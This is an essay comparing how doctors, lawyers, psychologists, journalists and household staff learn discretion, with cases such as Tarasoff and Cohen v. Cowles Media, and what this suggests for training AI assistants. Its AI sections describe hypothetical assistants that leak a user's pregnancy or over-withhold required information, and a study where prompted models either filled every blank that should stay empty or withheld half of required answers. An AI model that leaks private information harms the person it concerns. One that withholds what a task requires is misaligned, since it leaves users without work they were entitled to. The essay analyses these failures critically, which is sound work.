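# How professions teach discretion, and what their methods suggest for training AI assistants

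## What discretion is and how people and AI assistants are trained

Discretion is good judgement about what to say, to whom and when, including when to say nothing. Some occupations need it because their members learn private things through their ordinary work, as a doctor does when reading test results or a housekeeper does when tidying the bathroom cabinet. The philosopher Sissela Bok (1983), in *The Limits of Confidentiality*, described secrecy as an old duty among doctors, lawyers and priests that accountants, bankers and social workers had begun to claim as well. She also thought the duty helps an occupation pass for a profession, which is a reason not to treat a code of ethics as evidence of how its members behave.

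AI assistants are now in a similar position. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) define an advanced assistant as software that people direct in everyday language and that plans and carries out actions for them, in line with their expectations. "Assistant" also covers language-model systems that only answer questions. An assistant that uses tools such as email is usually called an agent. An agent with access to someone's inbox and calendar can easily hold as much private information as a secretary, and its user may ask it to write to strangers.

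### Confidentiality, privilege and reticence

Confidentiality is a duty, usually with stated exceptions, not to pass on information received in a particular relationship. An accountant who prepares a woman's tax return must not tell her brother what she earns.

Legal privilege is narrower than the duty of confidentiality and concerns evidence. Suppose a driver tells his lawyer that he had been drinking before a crash. If the other side calls the lawyer as a witness, privilege ordinarily blocks the question. If the lawyer instead heard about the drinking from a barman, the lawyer still may not repeat it at dinner. Under Minnesota's rules for lawyers, published by the state's Revisor of Statutes, the duty of confidentiality covers everything relating to the client's case, whatever the source, and applies when no court is compelling anyone to speak.

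Reticence means holding back what no rule forbids saying, because the situation makes it unwelcome or needless. In one example, a student named Bernhard learns from his adviser how a fellow student, Schmidt, did in an exam. If Schmidt asks whether the adviser talked about her exam and Bernhard says no, he lies, but he doesn't lie by staying silent when she hasn't asked. P. Aarne Vesilind's *Commentary on "Confidentiality Concerns"* argues that silence deceives only where people expect the information to be shared. Much of discretion depends on that expectation, which changes from one setting to the next.

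### Contextual integrity

The most developed account of such expectations is contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as appropriate flow, which means that information moves according to the legitimate norms of the setting it came from. Under this definition, a tenant who shows a landlord proof of income gives up no privacy, since landlords and tenants both expect this. Many other definitions equate privacy with secrecy, or with a person's control over facts about themselves.

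To compare a flow of information with a norm, one has to fill in five parameters:

- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the subject, meaning the person whom the information is about;
- the type of information;
- the condition of transfer, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle: with consent, in confidence, under a warrant, for payment and so on.

Leaving out one of the five parameters makes the description ambiguous. Nissenbaum cites two large survey experiments in which people judged short scenarios. All five parameters affected their judgments, and different people interpreted an incomplete description differently.

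Suppose a woman named Ana is ten weeks pregnant and has told almost nobody. Five people know. The subject and the type of information are the same throughout the table below. The last column gives what most people in each setting would probably expect, though laws and codes add exceptions.

| Sender, and how they know | Recipient | Condition of transfer | Likely judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, who ordered the test | Radiographer about to X-ray Ana's hip | For Ana's own care | Tell |
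| Employer's lawyer, who read it in a file on a disputed promotion | Friend at another law firm | Informal advice | Describe the problem only if the friend cannot work out whose it is |
| Therapist, who heard it in a session | Ana's husband, who telephones to ask | Without Ana's consent | Tell him nothing |
| Reporter, who heard it off the record | Newspaper readers | Against the terms of the conversation | Do not print |
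| Housekeeper, who saw the vitamins | Dinner guest who wonders why Ana refuses wine | Idle curiosity | Change the subject |

A small change in one cell can reverse the answer. If Ana had spoken to the reporter on the record about how her firm treats pregnant staff, the purpose of the conversation would be to publish what she said. If the doctor said the same sentence to Ana's employer instead of the radiographer, it would be a betrayal.

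The lawyer's client is the firm, not Ana, so the lawyer may well have to discuss the pregnancy with the firm's management, whatever Ana would prefer, because advice on the dispute depends on it. With the friend, the lawyer can use a hypothetical under the rules of the D.C. Bar, which regulates lawyers in Washington, as long as the listener is not reasonably likely to identify the client or the situation. The therapist's problem is subtler, because saying "I can't discuss what she told me about that" already partly answers the question. The housekeeper, who has promised nobody anything, can ask the cook to leave out the raw-milk cheese without giving a reason. Using a fact well without stating it is a large part of the skill, and the five parameters do not fully capture it because they describe transfers of information. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has made a related criticism of Nissenbaum,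 urging a sixth parameter for how the recipient uses the information, and Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded.

Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Interactive Glossary* turns the theory into a procedure. One identifies the setting, describes the flow of information, finds the relevant norms and checks the flow against them. If the flow conforms, the analysis stops. If it breaches a norm, or if no norm covers it (a "lacuna"), one then considers who gains and loses, wider values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purpose of the setting. Purpose matters in medicine, for example, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and sometimes other people's. Protecting health can also count against a patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

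The procedure starts with a presumption in favour of existing norms, and critics can reply that norms often persist because they suit the powerful. Nissenbaum concedes this danger and hopes the evaluation will expose it. The objection has some force in domestic service, where the employer generally decides what the housekeeper may repeat. For AI assistants, the lack of settled norms is a more pressing problem. Suppose Ana's assistant has read an email from her clinic and must now answer her manager's invitation to a ski weekend. Secretaries and friends offer partial models, but people have had little time to settle what an assistant should do.

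### Two ways to fail

The assistant could write to the manager that Ana is pregnant and cannot ski. This would be a leak, a disclosure that the norms of the setting do not allow. The next day, it could fill out an intake form for the hip clinic and leave the pregnancy box empty. This would be over-withholding, which means keeping back information that the task or duty required it to share. The empty box could harm Ana more than the leak, but it is less likely to lead to a complaint because people rarely find out that information was withheld.

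A score that counts only one of these errors rewards the other. Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, kept the two apart in a test at Google in which assistants filled in web forms for invented people. For each form they computed, in effect:

- utility = blanks filled correctly ÷ blanks that needed an answer
- leakage = blanks filled with anything at all ÷ blanks that should have stayed empty

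They then averaged each figure over the forms. One design used a single model, Gemma 2 27B, told to leave out anything inappropriate. Its utility was 0.90, among the best in the study, but its leakage was 1.00, meaning it filled every blank that it should have left empty. In another design, a second copy of the model first reasoned about each blank and decided whether the first copy would see it. With Gemini Pro, this lowered leakage to 0.00 and utility to 0.56. Anyone choosing by leakage alone would have picked an assistant that failed on nearly half of the required answers. Some of those failures may be wrong answers rather than withheld ones, because both lower utility. These models are long out of date, but a leakage score alone can hide low utility in any model.

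Overall accuracy does not solve the problem either. The researchers asked eight people which of 51 kinds of information were necessary for each of 14 sorts of form, and overrode their answers where a law or regulation settled the matter. This left 87 pairings marked as necessary, 470 as unnecessary and 185 as unsure. Leaving out the unsure pairings, an assistant that never disclosed anything would agree with 84 per cent of the labels and be useless. The unsure pairings, about a quarter of the total, show that people do not fully agree on what discretion requires, even for something as plain as a form.

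### Tacit knowledge

If the norms are partly unsettled and the cases endlessly varied, written rules can only partly guide a learner. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic explanation in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where he wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." The standard example is a cyclist who keeps her balance but cannot say how. Polanyi distinguished attending to a thing from relying on it. A batsman attends to the ball while relying on his awareness of the bat, and if he looks at the bat, he misses. In the same way, people read a mood in a face from signs they could list only vaguely. Tacit knowledge is knowledge of the details someone relies on in this way.

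Polanyi's argument covers professional judgement too. A medical student can memorise the symptoms of every disease, but the knowledge is useless until the student can apply it at the bedside, which takes practice under a teacher. According to Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, every skill has elements that nobody can specify, so people learn it far better by watching and imitating a master than from verbal instruction and trial and error. The apprentice even picks up rules that the master could not state. Discretion looks like a skill of this kind. The housekeeper has to hear whether the guest is making conversation or fishing for information, and no manual lists the tones of voice that distinguish the two. However, apprentices copy whatever they see, including bad habits, and educators call what trainees absorb in this way the hidden curriculum.

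Kant had earlier reached a similar conclusion by logic, arguing that a rule does not determine when it applies. A second rule for applying the first would need a third, and so on without end, so at some point a person must use judgement. Kant thought that a physician or a judge may know excellent rules and still misapply them in a particular case, and that examples sharpen judgement.

Nyiri (1988), in *Tradition and Practical Knowledge*, quotes Kant's argument and then questions it. By the 1980s engineers had built expert systems, programs that diagnosed some diseases using rules of thumb that interviewers had laboriously extracted from specialists. If a machine with no apprenticeship can apply such rules, perhaps the tacit part of a skill is only knowledge that nobody has yet written down. Nyiri distinguishes two kinds of tradition. One is a convenient shorthand for information that people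 could, with effort, put into words. The other carries knowledge that is lost when separated from the way people hand it on, and Nyiri believes that traditions of this kind exist. It is an open question which kind discretion belongs to, and the answer matters a great deal for AI assistants.

Today's assistants change that dispute, because their developers do not have to extract rules from experts. Nyiri describes how a doctor learns to recognise a particular heart sound. A teacher presents many cases in which the sound is known to be present, and others in which it is known to be absent, until the student can tell them apart to an expert's satisfaction. Machine learning from labelled examples works in much the same way. The difficulty of putting a skill into words, which Polanyi pointed out, is therefore less of an obstacle to training a machine than it first appears. The obstacle may instead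 be the examples, since a written case leaves out most of what an apprentice sees and hears.

### How developers make an assistant

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. (Formally, it reduces the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct fragment.) The text includes both codes of medical ethics and gossip columns, and a model that has only been pretrained can continue either, since nothing in the procedure favours discreet text.

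Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. These are typically conversations in which a person or another model has written the kind of response the developer wants. The model usually still learns by predicting the next fragment of text. A developer who wanted a discreet assistant could include a few thousand exchanges like the ski invitation, each with a good reply.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and training changes its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people, from a second model that imitates people's preferences or applies written principles, or from an automatic check. The scoring rule can encourage either of the two errors. Suppose a response earns *a* points for each required fact it contains and loses *b* points for each leak. If *a* is zero, no response can score higher than silence,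 so training will push the model towards silence. Setting *b* to zero instead removes the penalty for leaks, so the model has no incentive to withhold anything.

After these stages the weights normally stay fixed while people use the assistant, and written instructions are one way to steer it. The company that offers the assistant usually places text before every conversation describing the assistant's role and limits. The model reads this text along with the user's requests and the rest of the conversation. The designs that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues compared relied entirely on such instructions, sometimes with a few worked examples. In the most elaborate design, the model had to list the features of the information flow that contextual integrity calls for before deciding. With Gemini Ultra, the strongest model in the study, this design scored 0.86 for utility and 0.01 for leakage, slightly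 better on both than the other designs.

The other is persistent memory, which consists of facts about a user that the assistant keeps from earlier conversations and can use later. Usually the software stores notes or old passages and inserts the relevant ones into the text that the model reads. Memory makes an assistant more useful, but it also removes a protection that people get almost by accident when they go to different people for different kinds of help. Ana's doctor does not write her emails to her manager, but her assistant may advise her about nausea in March and draft a letter about her workload in April, with the pregnancy in its notes both times.

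Because its weights are fixed, an assistant also does not learn on the job as a junior doctor does. If Ana tells it that it has said too much, the correction lasts for that conversation, or for as long as a note about it is saved in her account. The correction affects other users only if the developer uses it in a later round of training.

These stages resemble some of the ways people learn discretion. Written instructions look like a professional code, fine-tuning examples like casebooks, and reinforcement learning like rehearsal in front of a critical teacher. This resemblance is not evidence that the method works, and for some human methods even the resemblance is doubtful. A lawyer who breaks a confidence can lose a licence, for example, and a housekeeper may have spent years learning one family's habits. The question is which human methods have a working counterpart in the training of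 an assistant, and which depend on something an assistant does not have.

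## What professional codes, household manuals and court rulings require

The Hippocratic Oath, a Greek text from around the fourth century BC, contains one sentence on discretion. The physician swears to keep secret whatever he sees or hears, in his practice or outside it, that should not be repeated. The oath lists no exceptions because it leaves the physician to decide what should not be repeated, which is most of what makes discretion difficult. Modern codes leave less to the professional's judgment. They set a default, protect particular people, and specify how serious a danger must be before someone may or must speak.

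### Whom the rules protect

*Disclosing patients' personal information*, guidance from the General Medical Council, which registers doctors in the UK, lets a doctor disclose what a patient has revealed if the patient consents, if the law requires or permits it, if it benefits a patient who lacks the capacity to decide, or if the public interest justifies it. Most everyday sharing relies on implied consent. For example, a doctor can tell a radiographer that a patient is pregnant without asking her, provided that patients can easily find out how the hospital uses their information, she has not objected, and the radiographer understands that the information is confidential. A doctor who suspects that the disclosure would surprise the patient should ask first.

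*Confidentiality as a medical student*, by the British Medical Association (the doctors' trade union), reduces the duty of confidentiality to a test of "no surprises". The test is close to Nissenbaum's idea that information should flow as people in a setting expect, and a student can apply it on a ward round. As well as diagnoses, the duty covers which clinics a patient has attended and anything that a student merely remembers.

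Most US states have adapted their confidentiality rules for lawyers from the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.6*, a model with no force until a state adopts it. Under the model, a lawyer may not reveal information relating to a client's case unless the client gives informed consent, the work implies permission, or one of seven exceptions applies. The lawyer must also make reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure.

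The American Psychological Association's code, in the version that took effect in 2017, has a similar default but puts more emphasis on telling clients the limits of confidentiality early. Psychologists must normally explain these limits at the first meeting and again if circumstances change. Without consent, they may disclose only what the law requires, or what it permits for a valid purpose such as protecting someone from harm, consulting a colleague or collecting a fee. Clients who know from the start that a psychologist may report a serious threat can decide what to reveal, though they may still feel betrayed if the psychologist reports one.

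The Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics*, the main American code for journalists, instead makes disclosure the default. Reporters should identify their sources clearly, because readers need to judge a source's motives. They owe a source confidentiality only if they promise it, so the code urges them to be careful about making promises and to keep the ones they make. The promise protects the source. The person the source is talking about has a much weaker claim, which is that the journalist should weigh the harm of publishing against the public's need to know.

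No regulator licensed housekeepers or footmen, and their written rules come from manuals. Two British examples are Isabella Beeton's *Book of Household Management* (1861) and *Rules for the Manners of Servants in Good Families*, which the Ladies' Sanitary Association published in 1901. The rules in these manuals protect the employer. The table lists them beside the professional codes.

| Occupation | Default | Whom it protects | Exceptions | Threshold |
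|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors (UK) | Keep patient information confidential | The patient, and trust in doctors generally | Consent; law; benefit of a patient who lacks capacity; public interest | Silence may expose others to death or serious harm |
| Lawyers (US model rule) | Reveal nothing about the client's case | The client | Consent; permission that the work implies; seven listed exceptions | Reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm; for financial loss, a crime or fraud that used the lawyer's services |
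| Psychologists (US) | Keep client information confidential | The client | Consent; legal requirement; purposes that the law permits | No fixed level of danger in the code; state law supplies one |
| Journalists (US) | Publish, and name sources | The public; a source only after a promise | A promise of anonymity | The source risks harm and has information unavailable elsewhere |
| Household staff (manuals) | Repeat nothing and volunteer nothing | The employer | Necessary information, given quietly to the employer | The servant judges what is necessary |

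### How serious a danger must be

The General Medical Council's *Disclosures for the protection of patients and others* comes closest to giving a step-by-step method. Suppose a patient with uncontrolled seizures insists on driving. The doctor first considers whether to ask for consent to report it and, if the patient refuses, considers the reasons. The doctor then weighs the harm disclosure could do to the patient, including the chance that he will avoid treatment, against the danger to others and the benefit of disclosure. The doctor must also consider the damage to trust if people think doctors readily report patients, and look for a less intrusive way to prevent the danger. Where practicable, the doctor takes independent advice, if possible without naming the patient. A doctor who decides to disclose should normally tell the patient beforehand and must record the reasons.

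When only the patient is at risk, a competent adult who refuses to let a doctor report domestic violence should usually get her way, even if the refusal leaves her in danger of death. The General Medical Council allows disclosure without consent in very exceptional cases, such as when there is clear evidence of an imminent and serious assault that nothing less intrusive could prevent, but warns that the law here is uncertain. The doctor therefore has to consider who would be harmed and whether that person has chosen to run the risk, as well as how serious the harm would be.

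Every exception in the American Bar Association's confidentiality rule permits disclosure and none requires it, so a lawyer who is sure that a client will kill someone may lawfully say nothing under that rule. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* points out that a lawyer in Illinois, by contrast, "shall" reveal what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. The opinion responded to a lawyer who asked whether he had to inform the court that his client could not stop using heroin and was breaching the conditions of his release.

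The threshold has also changed. Until the early 2000s, the model rule allowed a lawyer to speak only if death or serious injury was imminent. FindLaw's *Debate Over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers’ Competing Obligations* gives the example of an imaginary company that dumps plutonium, which will reach the groundwater and kill people some years later. The lawyer had to keep quiet because the deaths were too far off. The threshold now depends on how certain the harm is, not how soon it will come. The Oregon State Bar quotes the official comment on a similar case, in which a client has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water. The lawyer may tell the authorities if people who drink the water face a present and substantial risk of a life-threatening disease and disclosure would remove the threat or reduce the number of victims.

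Some harms fall outside the exceptions. In 1982, a client told two public defenders in Chicago that he had committed a murder for which another man, Alton Logan, was facing trial. They wrote an affidavit, locked it in a box and kept silent until the client died in 2007. Logan spent 26 years in custody. Most lawyers did not read the exception for death or substantial bodily harm as covering wrongful imprisonment. Yet the model rule lets a lawyer reveal confidences to win a dispute with a client, which can include a dispute over the bill. This gives some support to Bok's suspicion that confidentiality partly serves the profession.

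### Tarasoff: from warning to protecting

A court set a more demanding rule for therapists. In the summer of 1969, Prosenjit Poddar was an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley. He told his therapist, the psychologist Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He did not name her, but his description made clear that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore believed him. Two psychiatric colleagues agreed that Poddar should be in a mental hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police for help, first in person and then by letter.

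The officers picked Poddar up, found him rational, and released him after he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter, told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's therapy notes, and ruled out any further attempt to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share a flat with him near her home, and on 27 October, after she had returned, he went to her house and killed her.

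This is the parents' account. The hospital's lawyers argued that even if it was true, the therapists owed nothing to a woman who was not their patient, and a lower court dismissed the claim. Moore had already broken confidentiality by telling the police, who could detain Poddar but chose not to. Tarasoff could have avoided him, but she knew nothing of the threat. The dispute was over the recipient, one of Nissenbaum's five parameters.

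In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974), the Supreme Court of California revived the parents' claim and announced a duty to warn. A doctor or therapist who determines, or should determine, that a warning is essential to avert danger arising from a patient's condition must by law give it. As a second ground, the court reasoned that the bungled attempt to confine Poddar might have put him off therapy and so made him more dangerous, which would leave the therapists partly responsible for the danger.

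Psychiatrists objected strongly to the ruling. Weinstock, Vari and colleagues (2006), in *Back to the Past in California*, recount that the American Psychiatric Association asked for a rehearing, arguing that therapists predict violence badly and that treatment depends on confidentiality. The police also wanted a rehearing, because the ruling exposed them to liability. The court reheard the case, which was rare.

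The second ruling, the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), replaced the duty to warn with a duty to protect. If a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim or people likely to alert the victim, calling the police, or taking other steps that the circumstances reasonably require. The justices removed the police from the case and held that the therapists were immune from claims over their failure to confine Poddar, but the parents could still sue over the failure to warn.

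The majority accepted that therapists often err in predicting danger and required only the ordinary skill of the profession. Moore could not rely on the difficulty of prediction, because he had predicted correctly. The majority also considered some unnecessary warnings acceptable for the sake of saving lives. Justice Stanley Mosk agreed that the parents had a claim but rejected liability for dangers that a therapist should have foreseen but did not. He asked what professional standard could exist for predictions that the profession could not make reliably. He also doubted that the law should require more than Moore's call to the police.

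The ruling is best known for the line "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," but it also addresses when and how therapists should disclose a threat. Patients often voice threats but rarely carry them out, so the justices did not want therapists to report threats routinely. When disclosure is necessary, the therapist should make it "discreetly, and in a fashion that would preserve the privacy of his patient" as far as preventing the danger allows. A therapist might therefore tell a woman that a named man has threatened her and is at large, without mentioning his childhood, his diagnosis or anything else he said in therapy.

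Many people continued to speak of a duty to warn rather than a duty to protect, as Weinstock and colleagues complain, and the error eventually entered the law. A 1986 California statute was meant to give therapists the option of warning both the victim and the police, after which nobody could sue them for failing to protect. But the statute said the duty "shall be discharged" this way, and judges later read "shall" as "must".

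Gene Colello's father told his son's therapist, David Goldstein, that Colello was thinking of harming Keith Ewing, the new partner of Colello's ex-girlfriend. Goldstein urged the father to get Colello into hospital, and the father did. When the hospital psychiatrist planned to discharge Colello, Goldstein argued against it. The psychiatrist discharged him anyway, and the next day Colello killed Ewing and then himself. In 2004, an appeal court held that Ewing's parents could sue Goldstein for not warning Ewing or the police.

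That reading created bad incentives. A therapist who thought hard about a threat, concluded that a warning would inflame the patient, and hospitalized the patient instead was automatically liable if the patient later harmed someone, while a careless therapist who never believed the threat apparently owed no duty. California's legislature changed the wording in 2006 so that a warning was sufficient but no longer compulsory. Across the states, Weinstock and colleagues counted 27 with a duty in legislation, nine that permitted warnings without requiring them, 13 with no definitive law, and Virginia, which rejected the duty.

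Poddar served four years in prison and went home to India, where he was last reported to be happily married, according to the Daily Journal's *Hindsight*.

### Did the duty save lives?

The psychiatrists' second objection, that the duty would drive patients away, was an empirical prediction. If dangerous people stop confiding in therapists, or avoid treatment altogether, a rule that saves some victims could cost the lives of others. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested this with homicide rates. The states had introduced different kinds of duty at different times, so he could compare changes within each state. In outline, such a model is:

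homicide rate = state effect + year effect + *β* × (1 if the state has a mandatory duty, otherwise 0) + error

The state effect absorbs lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana being more violent than Vermont. The year effect absorbs anything that affects the whole country at once. *β* then measures the extra change in states that adopted the duty, compared with states that did not adopt it in the same period. Edwards estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or about 5 per cent. He had reported the same percentage in his doctoral thesis, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), and that the result held up under alternative models and falsification tests, which look for an effect where there should be none.

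The design is far better than comparing states with and without the law at a single date, but it assumes that homicide would have followed the same path in both groups of states without the law. Many legislatures acted between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s, when killings linked to the crack cocaine trade rose sharply in some states and hardly at all in others. A year effect cannot remove a local surge, so if states tended to legislate as such a surge began, the model would wrongly attribute the extra killings to the law.

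The size of the estimate is also hard to believe. In a state of ten million people, 0.4 per 100,000 means 40 additional killings a year, even after subtracting the lives that warnings saved. The killers would all have to be people whom the duty kept out of therapy that would have stopped them, or who stayed in therapy but hid their intentions. Most people who kill are not in treatment or about to seek it. We also can't tell from state totals whether patients avoided therapists, therapists turned away risky patients, or something else changed. The study gives some reason to worry about compulsory warnings, but it does not establish that they cause deaths on anything like this scale, and it has little bearing on therapists who are permitted but not required to warn.

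Patients have grounds for caution. Weinstock and colleagues describe prosecutors who used the duty as a basis for compelling therapists to testify against their patients. They also describe two cases in which police who had received a warning arrested people already in locked psychiatric wards.

### Promises to sources

A court can order a journalist to break a promise of confidentiality. In 1969, Paul Branzburg of the Louisville *Courier-Journal* watched two young men make hashish from marijuana and wrote about it after promising not to identify them. A grand jury, which decides whether to bring criminal charges, ordered him to name them, and he refused. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the US Supreme Court heard his case together with those of two reporters who had covered the Black Panthers. It held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of the press, does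 not excuse a reporter from answering a grand jury's questions. Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, rejected the argument that writing about a crime is better than doing something about it.

Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, proposed a threshold much like those in the professional codes. Under his test, the government would have to show that the reporter probably has clearly relevant information, that it could not get that information in a less damaging way, and that its need is compelling. Justice Lewis Powell, who supplied the fifth vote for the majority, wrote separately that courts should balance press freedom against the duty to testify in each case. Many lower courts relied on his opinion to protect reporters, and most states have passed shield laws that offer varying degrees of protection. A judge may still try to override a reporter's promise of silence.

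The second case began shortly before Minnesota's 1982 election, when Dan Cohen, who was working for the Republican candidate for governor, offered reporters court records about Marlene Johnson, the rival party's candidate for lieutenant governor. The records showed that she had once been convicted of shoplifting about six dollars' worth of sewing materials, though a court later set the conviction aside. Reporters from two newspapers promised Cohen anonymity, but their editors decided that the attempt to smear Johnson was itself news and printed his name. Cohen lost his job the same day and sued.

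A jury awarded Cohen $200,000 in compensation and a larger sum in punitive damages, which an appeal court struck out. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment does not exempt a newspaper from a general law that enforces promises on which others rely. Minnesota's highest court then restored the $200,000. The editors had a respectable argument, because voters could learn more about the leak from Cohen's job than about Johnson from the shoplifting. The journalists' code also values such information. But reporters should consider a source's motives before they promise confidentiality, and these reporters had already promised it.

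The Society of Professional Journalists' *Anonymous Sources* warns that keeping a promise to a source can lead to "a grand jury, a judge and a jail cell". After *Cohen*, breaking one can also lead to a lawsuit. The society describes its ethics code as a guide and says that the First Amendment prevents it from being legally enforceable. iMediaEthics' *New Ethics Code for U.S. Society of Professional Journalists* adds that the society has no way to investigate complaints or discipline members. Doctors and lawyers can lose their licences, while a reporter who betrays a source risks a lawsuit, an editor's anger and, probably most important, the loss of future sources.

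### Reticence and the household manuals

The professional codes cover reticence only marginally. Doctors should disclose the minimum necessary for a purpose, and psychologists should leave irrelevant facts out of their reports. Some of the medical guidance concerns carelessness. According to the General Medical Council's *Confidentiality*, many improper disclosures are unintentional, as when people overhear a conversation at a reception desk. The British Medical Association warns students about being overheard in lifts and train carriages. The journalists' code goes furthest. It distinguishes a legal right to information from a good reason to publish it and discourages pandering to lurid curiosity.

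These rules mostly govern when protected facts can be shared with outsiders. They give little help in deciding whether to mention a fact to the person it concerns. A doctor at a wedding might notice that a patient across the table has started smoking again. A lawyer drafting a client's will might remember that the client's first marriage ended badly. Bringing this up with the patient or client wouldn't breach confidentiality, but in most circumstances the doctor and the lawyer shouldn't do it.

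Household manuals address discretion directly because staff saw nearly everything and worked within earshot of the family. The National Park Service's *Household Management at Hyde Park* describes the Vanderbilts' mansion in New York State, where maids stripped the beds and cleaned the bathrooms each morning while footmen answered the telephone and waited at table. The staff travelled with the family between five houses and a yacht. Some manual writers had worked in households themselves. Mary Elizabeth Carter, who wrote *Millionaire Households* (1902), called herself a deserter from the ranks of superintending housekeepers.

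Beeton, a journalist in her twenties who compiled much of her book from other people's work, observed that valets and lady's maids become their employers' confidants and see them at their most unguarded. She asked them for "a delicate reserve in speaking of their employers, either in praise or blame", and thought it as essential in the employers' absence as good manners in their presence. She was perceptive to include praise, because a maid who tells the neighbours how bravely her mistress is coping also reveals that her mistress is in difficulty.

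The 1901 *Rules* were more detailed. Servants should not smile at funny stories told in front of them or appear to notice the conversation at table. They should not offer information unless asked, and should then answer in as few words as possible. If they had to say something in front of visitors, they should say it quietly to the master or mistress. A footman who knew that the guest of honour's carriage had broken down was therefore supposed to tell one of them quietly. The rule covers when, to whom and how a servant should speak as well as what to say, and it allows for the danger of saying too little.

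The manuals are much weaker as ethical guidance. The reserve they demand comes from a class system in which employers expected servants to be nearly invisible. None of these passages contains anything like a doctor's public-interest exception, so a maid who saw her master beat a child would learn from them only to keep quiet. The manuals are also evidence of what employers wanted, which may be very different from what servants said to each other in the kitchen.

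A newcomer could not learn the job from the professional codes alone. The codes repeatedly require what is "reasonable", and *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), a draft revision from the American Psychological Association, defines that word as the prevailing professional judgement of psychologists doing similar work in similar circumstances. A trainee can learn what that judgement is mainly by working with those psychologists.

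## Fieldwork on how newcomers learn discretion on the job

The best-known account of learning at work is *Situated Learning* (1991), by the anthropologist Jean Lave and the educational theorist Etienne Wenger. They argued that apprentices learn mainly by taking part in the work, starting with useful but peripheral tasks in which mistakes do little harm. In the Liberian tailors' shops Lave had studied, apprentices sewed on buttons and hemmed cuffs long before they cut out a garment, because a bad cut ruins the cloth. Lave and Wenger call this "legitimate peripheral participation", where "legitimate" means that the others accept the newcomer as someone who belongs there and may watch and listen.

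One of their examples, Maya midwives in Yucatán, is closer to discretion. A midwife's daughter may sit quietly in a corner while her mother massages a pregnant woman. She hears stories about difficult births, and when she is older she carries messages and fetches supplies. Nobody regards this as teaching. By the time she attends births herself, she has spent years hearing how her mother talks to women about their bodies and, presumably, noticing what her mother doesn't repeat in the village.

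Apprentices learn much less if they cannot see the skilled work. Lave and Wenger describe trainee butchers in American supermarkets who spent their days at a wrapping machine, out of sight of the experienced meat cutters. Exercising discretion can itself mean keeping learners out of the room. A consultant who is about to tell a patient that her cancer has returned may ask the medical student to wait outside. This is considerate, but the student doesn't learn how to break such news.

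### The hidden curriculum in medicine

By the early 1990s, doctors and the public were calling for more ethics classes in medical schools. In *The hidden curriculum, ethics teaching, and the structure of medical education*, Hafferty and Franks (1994) argued that such classes are only a small part of a student's moral training, and that most of what shapes a doctor's professional identity belongs to the hidden curriculum, which schools barely acknowledge. They disputed the common belief that no course could decisively influence students' character or conduct, but they thought a course had to take account of the culture around it.

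The term soon came to cover almost anything that students learn outside class. Hafferty, Gaufberg and O'Donnell (2015), in *The Role of the Hidden Curriculum in “On Doctoring” Courses*, separate four kinds of lesson, illustrated here with examples about confidentiality:

- The formal curriculum is what the school says it teaches, such as a lecture on when doctors may disclose.
- The informal curriculum is unscripted teaching, as when a junior doctor tells a student to lower her voice at the bedside.
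- The hidden curriculum in the strict sense consists of lessons that nobody intends and that come from an institution's structure and culture. A hospital where doctors take sexual histories behind a curtain teaches students to behave as if curtains stopped sound.
- The null curriculum is what students infer from omissions. If no senior ever mentions gossip, they may conclude that it doesn't matter.

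New trainees notice inconsistencies that established staff no longer see, because they are trying to make sense of an unfamiliar place. As they settle in, they stop noticing too. A student in her first week may be the only person in a hospital lift who is startled to hear a patient's name, but she is also the least able to object.

Hafferty and colleagues describe one case in which students did object. A senior obstetrician offered them the chance to practise pelvic examinations on anaesthetised women who had not specifically agreed to it. When two students complained, he replied that the general consent form covered the practice and that the women would never know. The students' discussion group then decided that they would examine only women who had met them before the operation and said yes, and they told the obstetrician. The case concerns consent, but people also excuse gossip by saying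 that the patient will never find out. The students could use their regular group meeting to compare what a senior did with what they had learned in class, and many trainees have no such meeting.

At the Milan School of Medicine, researchers interviewed 57 of 81 third-year students, in three groups, about the values and implicit rules they had noticed during their first clinical internship. The students had learned that doctors reassure and protect patients, that doctors have more power than patients and respect some patients more than others, and that the disease comes first. They had also learned to respect the hierarchy and to leave patients' emotional needs to the nurses. The researchers concluded that the internship had taught a paternalistic model of medicine.

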